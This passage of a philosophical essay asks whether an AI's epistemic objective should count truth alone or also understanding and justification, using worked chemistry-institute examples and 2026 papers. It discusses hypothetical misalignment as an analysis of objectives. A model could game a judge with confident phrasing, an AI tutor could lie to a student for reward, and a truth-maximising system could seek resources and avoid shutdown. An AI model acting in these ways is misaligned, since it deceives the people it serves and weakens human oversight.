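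The most telling case came later that month, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. It says that any method of solving 3-SAT must take at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

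2^(n log log n / √log n)

steps, ignoring constants. The exponent, divided by n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any c.

The announcement came with a Lean proof. Within days, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted further proofs. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Fortnow (2026) says that both "smartly" aimed for simplicity instead of the best bounds, and recommends that readers who want to understand the result start with O'Donnell's paper. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists, two of whom had helped develop the hypothesis, to verify and study its proof.

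A stronger bound implies a weaker one, so someone who wanted as much truth as possible about 3-SAT would prefer the original paper. But the simpler papers seem better for understanding why the hypothesis fails. Elgin similarly claims that a simpler law can give more understanding than an accurate one, although the simpler proofs here contain no falsehoods.

A reader can check a proof step by step without understanding the result, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow found when he was a new graduate student in 1985. He spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt that he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow (2026) writes in *Reading Messy Proofs*. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. He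 now hopes that people, perhaps working with AI, will produce simpler versions of OpenAI's results that may supply the intuition.

The younger Fortnow believed a true theorem because he had checked its proof himself, and each step of that proof was true. He would have earned full marks under any reward described so far. His story is a better example than that of the student with the textbook, because she took everything on authority.

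A veritist could say that intuition is valuable because it leads to more theorems, and it often does. Fortnow reports, for instance, that another researcher quickly noticed a consequence of the refutation for a general model of computation, which O'Donnell's paper mentions. But Sipser was not asking for a new theorem, and it would be odd if Fortnow's feeling that he had nothing was only a prediction about his future work. Still, mathematicians are used to working without understanding. Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted their authors.

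Understanding also matters more for practical reasons now that proofs are easy to produce. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by theoretical computer scientists on whom universities should hire. They recommend considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and examining how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for example by having them explain the work at a blackboard. They probably recommend this because a candidate's explanation still shows what they can do, while a published proof no longer does, though it may instead be because they value understanding most.

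### Trusting a model nobody understands

Fortnow could trust mathematicians whose proofs he did not follow because mathematicians like them are usually right. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a similar view of computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. It holds that someone can be justified in believing the output of a system whose workings nobody can follow, provided there is good evidence that the system usually gives true results. They list four sources of evidence: tests of the program against its specification and against data, checks that different models agree, the track record of similar methods, and expert judgement. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the view to medical AI.

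Andrew Smart and colleagues argued in 2020 that reliability is not enough. They think people already take a reliabilist attitude to machine learning without saying so, and that this attitude leaves out moral justification. Suppose an opaque system identifies fraudulent benefit claims with 98 percent accuracy. An official may be justified in believing that a flagged claim is fraudulent, but the claimant can fairly ask for reasons before losing the money. Smart and colleagues conclude that where the stakes are moral, people need to supplement such a system with human procedures that can provide moral justification.

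The two sides disagree less than it seems. Durán and Jongsma also say that a reliable result alone does not justify a doctor in acting on it. The official owes the claimant a reason good enough for someone else, much as the geologist owed one to her employer. This shows that explanations have value, but that value could be moral rather than epistemic.

The orbit model suggests an objection that is about truth. Its record on orbits was excellent, but anyone who trusted it about forces for that reason would have been badly misled. A record supports belief only about questions similar enough to the ones in it, and it is hard to know which questions those are without some idea of how the system works. Durán can reply that his other sources of evidence, such as expert judgement, help to identify them. That seems fair for simulations, which people write using theories they understand. It is less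 convincing for systems that learn from data, because experts may understand them no better than anyone else does.

Emily Sullivan argues that people can sometimes gain understanding through an opaque model. In her view, understanding is usually limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than by the model's opacity. In one of her examples, a network recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding even though they can't follow its calculations. Another network was supposed to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces, but its success didn't explain anything because scientists had little independent evidence that the two were connected.

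Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. To *explain* why a mole is cancerous, a doctor needs to know what the network is responding to, and that requires some understanding of the network. The orbit model supports their view. It learned from thousands of orbits, so its predictions are clearly connected with them, but an astronomer who had only those predictions would be no closer to Newton's law. Sullivan's condition looks necessary for learning about the world from a model, but not sufficient for an explanation.

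### Can anyone score depth?

Vafa and colleagues could test for understanding because they already knew the law of gravity. In research, nobody knows the law yet, so a reward for depth has to rely on someone's judgement of which ideas are promising. Baig, Joren and Benton published a test of such judgement, TASTE, in August 2026. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the one that experts rated higher. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that people would agree with the experts 77 percent of the time, so human judges also disagree.

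Random guessing would score 50 percent on average and would reach 60 percent on 92 pairs about one time in 25, so the best model's lead over chance is not very secure. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are much better than their predecessors at problems with checkable answers, but they evidently don't agree more with experts about which research is worth doing. A developer who wants to reward what experts consider deep can't yet leave the scoring to a model, though the scores don't show whether the experts or the models are right when they disagree.

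Suppose a company did so anyway, using a judge that picks the better of two proposals 60 percent of the time. If each win earned one point, the better proposal would average 0.6 points and the weaker one 0.4. If confident phrasing raised the weaker proposal's chance of winning from 40 to 65 percent, a model would gain more from learning the phrasing (0.25 points) than from having the better idea (0.2 points).

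## Should an AI's epistemic objective name truth alone or several goods?

Suppose a chemistry institute has one month of computing time left on an AI research system and can spend it in any of three ways:

- P: An opaque model correctly predicts whether each of 1,000 new compounds will dissolve in water. Nobody can tell how it does this.
- U: The system finds one theory that explains why compounds dissolve, together with 100 correct predictions about new ones.
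- J: The system finds sound justifications for 400 results that chemists already believe. The results are true, but the chemists took them from an old handbook that they had no good reason to trust.

Which option is best depends on what the institute counts:

| What counts | P | U | J | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New true beliefs | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | P, U, J |
| New knowledge, if a reliable source is enough | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | P, J, U |
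| New knowledge, if someone has to follow the reasons | 0 | 100 | 400 | J, U, P |
| Understanding | None | One theory | A little, perhaps | U, J, P |

The two rows about knowledge differ because philosophers disagree about whether a good track record is enough reason to trust a system nobody understands. In the last row, J comes second only if some of its justifications are also explanations.

### Putting numbers on a theory and a justification

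A pluralist who wants all these things has to combine them somehow. The simplest way is a weighted sum in which each new truth counts 1, each justification in J counts j, and the theory in U counts u. The totals are then

P = 1,000

U = 100 + u

J = 400j.

U beats P when u is greater than 900, and J beats P when j is greater than 2.5. For example, if u is 950 and j is 2, the totals are 1,050 for U, 1,000 for P and 800 for J. If u is 500 and j is 3, J wins with 1,200 and U comes last with 600.

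The threshold for J is high, since justifying one true belief must be worth more than gaining two and a half new ones. A pluralist could value justification for its own sake but value it less than truth. Then j is below 1, J scores less than 400, and the pluralist prefers P, as a veritist would. Adding a good to an objective changes this choice only if the good's weight is large.

The result also depends on the assumption that J's justifications bring no new truths. Real justifications usually bring some, and if each taught the chemists three, J would yield 1,200, more new truths than P. Similarly, the sum credits U only with the 100 predictions that come with the theory. If chemists could use the theory to work out more than 900 further truths, a veritist too would choose U. For her, u would be a forecast of those truths, not a value that the theory has in itself.

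The calculation also assumes that all the predictions matter equally. A veritist who weights truths by importance might count each prediction about solubility as a tenth of a point, which would give P only 100 points. The thresholds for u and j would then fall to 90 and 0.25.

### The appeal of a single scale

If the objective includes only truth, the institute can choose P, explain why in one sentence, and tell whether next year's system is better than this year's. If it includes several goods, the total can rise despite a large loss in one of them. For example, if each theory counts as much as 950 correct predictions, a system that finds one more theory but makes 900 fewer correct predictions gets a higher total.

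Predictions are also easier to check than explanations. A chemist can test a prediction by putting the compound in water, but someone scoring a theory has to judge how much it explains, and the TASTE results suggest that developers can't yet leave such judgements to a model. Rewarding a system for its reasons has drawbacks too, since the system may learn to change what it writes without changing how it works.

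Members of the institute's board could also disagree about the weights. If one sets u at 850 and another sets it at 950, they will choose different projects even though they agree about everything each project would deliver. They might also disagree about which goods belong in the sum. Liu (2026), in *AI Virtue*, maps the epistemic virtues mentioned in 553 journal articles on AI published in 2024, and they range from "true" and "accurate" to "creative". A board that wanted to name every epistemic good would have trouble deciding where to end the list.

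However, naming only truth still requires weights. A veritist has to decide how bad errors are and how much each question matters. A pluralist has to decide both and also choose j and u, so the advantage of naming truth alone is that it leaves fewer weights to argue about.

### Checking, using and extending results

The case for naming several goods starts with what the chemists can do afterwards. With P, they have 1,000 correct predictions but can't tell when the model will start to fail. If they want a compound unlike any of the 1,000, they can only ask the model again. That is risky, because a model can fail on new kinds of questions, as the one trained on planetary orbits did when asked about forces. With U, they can see which features of a compound matter and design one that dissolves at body temperature. With J, they can find out which of their results would still be supported if a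 certain instrument turned out to be faulty.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) adds that people may need to understand a result even when nothing is wrong with it. Someone who understands a system as it develops can notice new possibilities, decide what to ask for next, or change her goals before the system acts on them. The paper also lists understanding as an end in itself, which people pursue out of curiosity or to take part in an intellectual culture.

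Only this last reason requires pluralism. A veritist can agree that people need to check, use and extend what AI systems tell them, because being able to do so will probably give them more true beliefs and fewer false ones. If the benefit is a new drug rather than a new truth, she can agree that it is good without calling it epistemic. So the practical case for rewarding explanations is strong, but it does little to support the claim that explanations are good for their own sake.

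### What is good and what to reward

What is finally good is a separate question from what to train a system on. A teacher who cares only about understanding might still set a multiple-choice test because she has 200 scripts to mark by Friday. Similarly, a hospital whose only aim is its patients' health might check whether its surgeons wash their hands, even after operations that go well.

In the same way, a veritist may reward good reasons as a safeguard. The 400 handbook results in J are all true, but in practice nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Suppose that 40 of them were false and that looking for justifications would lead the chemists to correct them. If a true belief counts 1 and a false one counts −L, each correction gains 1 + L, so the whole exercise gains

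40(1 + L),

which is more than P's 1,000 if L is greater than 24. That would be an absurd penalty for most errors about solubility, but perhaps not for an error about a lethal dose. Marchal and colleagues give another reason of this kind. If AI systems come to know more than people do in some fields, people will no longer be able to score the answers, and will have to judge instead whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

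A pluralist may still reward only correct answers. She might think that any reward for understanding would go to whatever sounds deep, and that a system will need some understanding anyway to answer questions that are new enough. She would then be using truth to measure understanding, which she also values, as a teacher does with a multiple-choice test.

The philosophical question still matters, because the veritist and the pluralist would stop using their safeguards and substitutes in different circumstances. If a checker could certify every answer with perfect reliability, the veritist would have no epistemic reason to keep paying for the reasons behind the answers, unless those reasons led to further truths. The pluralist would still want them and would now have money to spare. Mathematics, with its machine-checked proofs, is already close to this situation. A company that keeps rewarding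 its system for finding simpler proofs of theorems it has already checked is either hoping for new theorems or valuing understanding for its own sake.

### Whose beliefs should count?

The example has so far assumed that the chemists believe everything the system tells them. Suppose instead that they can take in only 200 results in the month. If the objective counts what *people* come to believe, P is worth 200, U is still worth 100 + u, and J is worth 200j. U now beats P if u is greater than 100, and J beats P if j is greater than 1. The other 800 predictions count only if the system's own beliefs count, or if someone will eventually read them.

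Some researchers deny that there are any such beliefs to count. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model only completes patterns in text. They describe its output as a walk through a network of words, where each step depends on how likely a word is to follow the ones before it. On their view, a true sentence and a false one are both just likely continuations. If they are right, the 1,000 predictions in P are not true beliefs until somebody believes them.

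Their description of how the text comes out is accurate, but it doesn't settle what goes on inside the model. A system might have to track which steps follow from which to predict the next word of a proof, and whether it does is a question for experiments like the one on orbits. The answer matters less for choosing an objective than it may seem, because developers can score a stated probability the same way whether or not there is a belief behind it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) also takes no position on whether systems have minds, and uses words such as "belief" only to describe how they respond to claims and evidence.

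Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise a more important worry about users. A search engine returns several documents and leaves people to compare them, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer. The user may have "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". In the terms of the worked example, the system might have an excellent justification for its answer but pass on only the answer. The system's record may still justify the user's belief, just as a visitor to Chicago may rely on a well-informed stranger, but the user can't defend that belief or see when it stops being true.

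Users also want different things at different times. Marchal and colleagues describe a conflict between satisfying one's curiosity quickly and understanding a subject in the long run. A student might be glad to have an AI system turn her page of notes into a finished essay, but she would learn very little, even if every sentence were true. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the system might instead ask what she thinks of the structure, if that is the help she wants.

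Without the condition about what she wants, a system whose objective counts users' true beliefs could produce them by any method, including the one Big Brother used with the encyclopaedia. Adding understanding to the objective wouldn't remove this problem, because a system could also pester people into understanding things they don't want to study.

### When a falsehood pays

Objectives that count truths have a related problem, which Roderick Firth noticed. *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker 2013) illustrates it with Richard Fumerton's version of the case. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he does not. Her only chance of a grant is from a religious organisation that funds believers, and she lies so badly that she would have to believe in God to get it. With the money, she would learn a great many important truths and correct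 many of her errors. If she is right about God, and wants as much true belief and as little false belief as possible, she should make herself believe one falsehood and take the grant.

Berker thinks almost everyone will agree that this belief would not be justified. He draws the general lesson that whether a person should believe one proposition never depends on what believing it would do for her beliefs about other propositions. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they would kill one patient to save five.

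A veritist could try to avoid the result by counting only the beliefs a person has at the moment and ignoring the later discoveries. Berker replies with the case of a person considering a paradox, a set of three plausible claims that can't all be true. A friend who knows the solution tells her that exactly one is false, but she can't work out which, so she gives up and goes back to believing all three. She immediately has two true beliefs and one false one, yet she ought to suspend judgement. If a false belief is more than twice as bad as a true one is good, the same problem arises with a paradox that has more claims.

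Reliabilists can say that the scientist's belief is unjustified because she formed it by wishful thinking. But Berker describes a process that is a problem for them too. Whenever someone considers whether a number is prime, she concludes that it isn't. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so she is right about 92 percent of the numbers in that range, and her success rate approaches 100 percent as the range grows. Her belief that 7 is not prime comes from a highly reliable process, but it is still a bad belief. A language model that always answered "not prime" would score about 92 percent on a test of randomly chosen numbers below a million.

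Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn reply in *A defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2014) that reliabilism survives these arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes two ways to answer them. One is to find a version of the theory that doesn't permit such exchanges and show that it still explains what we should believe in terms of what is good. The other is to accept the exchanges and explain why they seem wrong. The second answer is easier to accept for actions than for beliefs. It might be sensible for the scientist to take a pill that made her believe in God, even though nothing would support the belief.

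Berker argues that recognising more than one final good doesn't help, because most pluralists still count true belief as one of the goods, so the same trade-offs arise. A pluralist could reply that the scientist gives up more than truth, since her belief in God would also be unjustified and would fit badly with her other beliefs. But this only increases the number of new truths she needs to come out ahead. If the false belief loses her 3 points and the lack of justification another 3, seven new truths worth one point each would be enough. Berker says it would be amazingly convenient if the other losses offset the gain in every such case.

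Pluralism can even allow an institute to accept false beliefs in exchange for a theory. With u at 950, the institute already gives up 900 correct predictions for one theory. If each false belief subtracts 3 points, the theory could add 16 false beliefs and still beat P, by 1,002 to 1,000. A veritist would refuse that exchange unless she expected the theory to lead to more truths later.

It takes a limit on how one may pursue the goods to rule out these exchanges, however many goods there are. A student might study hard because she wrongly believes she is brilliant at chemistry. An AI tutor whose reward depended on how much its students learned would have a reason to tell her that she is. A penalty of 50 points for each false belief wouldn't prevent this if she went on to learn 51 truths worth a point each. A rule that the tutor must never assert what it believes is false would prevent it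 however many truths she learned.

Veritists and pluralists can both adopt such a rule. A veritist who thinks truth is only something to promote has to defend the rule on practical grounds, perhaps by arguing that tutors that lied for good reasons would soon lie for bad ones. The rule needs less defence on a view like Sylvan's, which asks people to respect the truth as well as promote it.

### Answering questions or collecting truths

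The tutor has a reason to lie because its reward depends on what happens later. A developer can avoid this by scoring each answer only for its accuracy on the question asked. Telling the student she is brilliant then counts as a wrong answer, and the truths she later learns do not add to the tutor's reward.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar line between restricted and unrestricted theories of what to believe. Under Isaac Levi's restricted theory, a scientist should accept a hypothesis because it is likely and informative, even if accepting a rival would get her onto a project where she would learn far more. An unrestricted theory would count everything she learned on the project.

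The difference affects much more than what an AI system says. If the objective is to increase the stock of truths, then more data, sensors, computing power and money would all help. So would staying switched on, since a system can't discover anything after it is shut down. The stock is never complete, and the reason to add to it is the same whether the truths are for the system or for its users. The system could also serve this objective by looking for easy truths, like the person who spent a year measuring sand.

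A reward for accuracy on given questions provides no such general reason, though it can provide a small one. In 1997 Graham Oddie proved that if someone scores her beliefs with a proper scoring rule and updates by Bayes' rule, she can never expect free evidence to make her score worse. Take the doctor with the diagnostic test, who starts out 40 percent confident that her patient is ill. Without the test, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With it, she has a 44 percent chance of ending up 73 percent confident and a 56 percent chance of ending up 14 percent confident, so her expected penalty is about

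0.44 × 0.198 + 0.56 × 0.122 = 0.156.

So the doctor has a reason to order the test even though she cares only about being accurate on this one question. An AI system has the same kind of reason to look things up before it answers, if its training rewards the better answers that result. But this reason is limited, because no amount of evidence about this patient can gain the doctor more than 0.24, and once she is certain, more evidence gains her nothing.

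Developers can remove even this reason by fixing the evidence in advance and making the reward independent of an answer's effects. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without having goals in it, takes this approach. *AI Safety* (2026) says that the system's predictions earn no reward for their effects once it is in use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that such a predictor need not choose its outputs to achieve anything, though people could still build it into a system that does.

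Berker complains that philosophers who tell us to ignore the later effects of a belief have no motive except to escape counterexamples. Whether or not that complaint is fair in epistemology, a developer who doesn't want a research system to go looking for money has a very good reason to make it ignore those effects. The drawback is that somebody else has to decide which questions are worth asking. In the institute's case, the board chooses between P, U and J, and the system is not rewarded for influencing the choice.

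### Two proposals from 2026

Two 2026 papers describe in more detail what AI systems should aim at when they form and share beliefs. Both include aims beyond correct answers, but they differ on how fully anyone can specify good reasoning in advance.

Marchal and colleagues set three requirements for AI systems that people can trust as sources of knowledge. The system must be competent, which includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and explaining why experts disagree. Its claims must be open to refutation, so it should be able to provide a record of its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would overturn its conclusion. And it should behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its views.

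They note that today's systems pursue accuracy mostly as a means, for instance by checking a citation because a reward depends on it. They would like to train systems to seek out evidence, including evidence against the systems' own views. This is close to rewarding a system for accumulating truths, which gives it some reason to want more access and more data. As a remedy, they propose confining each system to the tools it needs and requiring a person's approval for anything further. That seems wise, but safety then depends on the confinement, which a system that only answers given questions has less reason to test.

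Loi starts from an experiment on how AI systems judge arguments. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, rated the strength of arguments about US policy on AI from 0 to 1. The text of each argument stayed the same, and only the organisation named as its source changed:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

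The source mattered a great deal for one argument and hardly at all for the other, whereas a simple preference for one organisation would have shifted both rows by the same amount. Loi thinks the system most likely marked the first argument down because an anti-war group would not be expected to make it, although the experiment doesn't prove this. In earlier tests, another model gave opposite answers in two conversations about whether the source of an argument should matter.

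Loi argues that the obvious remedy, making systems ignore sources, would throw away evidence. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, the admission is more credible because it could seriously harm the executive's interests. Loi contrasts two kinds of "epistemic constitution", a set of published rules for how an AI system should reason. A Platonic constitution lays down the correct method in advance and normally has the system ignore who is speaking. A Liberal one, which Loi prefers, protects the conditions under which people can inquire together. It rules out any policy that people who want inquiry to be cooperative and self-correcting could reasonably reject.

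Eight principles follow from that test. Under these principles, a system should show its reasons, say where its claims come from, state its confidence accurately, answer objections, and revise its policies when there is good reason to. It should also represent disagreements fairly, give the same verdict when only the wording changes, and give credit to testimony that disadvantages the speaker.

The Platonic constitution, which Loi calls "monist", is monist about *methods*, so its contrast with the Liberal constitution is not the contrast between veritism and pluralism. A veritist can accept everything said about the tobacco executive, because we consider the source in order to get at the truth. None of the eight principles explicitly requires beliefs to be true, but an inquiry can correct itself only if there is something for it to get right. A veritist could therefore accept the whole Liberal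 constitution as a good way for people and machines to find things out when nobody already knows the right answers.

The deeper disagreement with the weighted sum is about adding up effects across people. Loi borrows the test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a principle's effects as reasons that particular people can give against it, not as "a single aggregate score to maximize". Someone misled by a system could object even if a thousand other users had learned something as a result. The test protects each inquirer much as Berker wants to protect each proposition, and it would rule out the tutor's lie.

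Marchal and colleagues are more willing to balance goods against one another, but acknowledge that this is hard. A full account of a system's reasoning can be so long that people ignore it, and some studies suggest that merely having an explanation makes users trust the system too much. A user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat may also find the evidence against it tiresome. Marchal and colleagues suggest keeping a few fixed limits, such as on inciting violence, adding wider context by default and letting the user decide from there.

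Neither proposal is ready to use as a reward. Loi leaves open whether developers should train the principles into a system or write them into its instructions, and leaves turning them into standards an auditor could apply for future work. Marchal and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to measure the health of a society's shared knowledge, and that any loss of people's own skills could take years to show.

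Both papers would help the institute's board somewhat. Under either, the opaque model in P would have to report its confidence and disclose that it could give no reasons, and the justifications in J would have to be ones that chemists could examine and dispute. But these standards cover how a system should present and defend its results, and neither paper says how many correct predictions a theory is worth.
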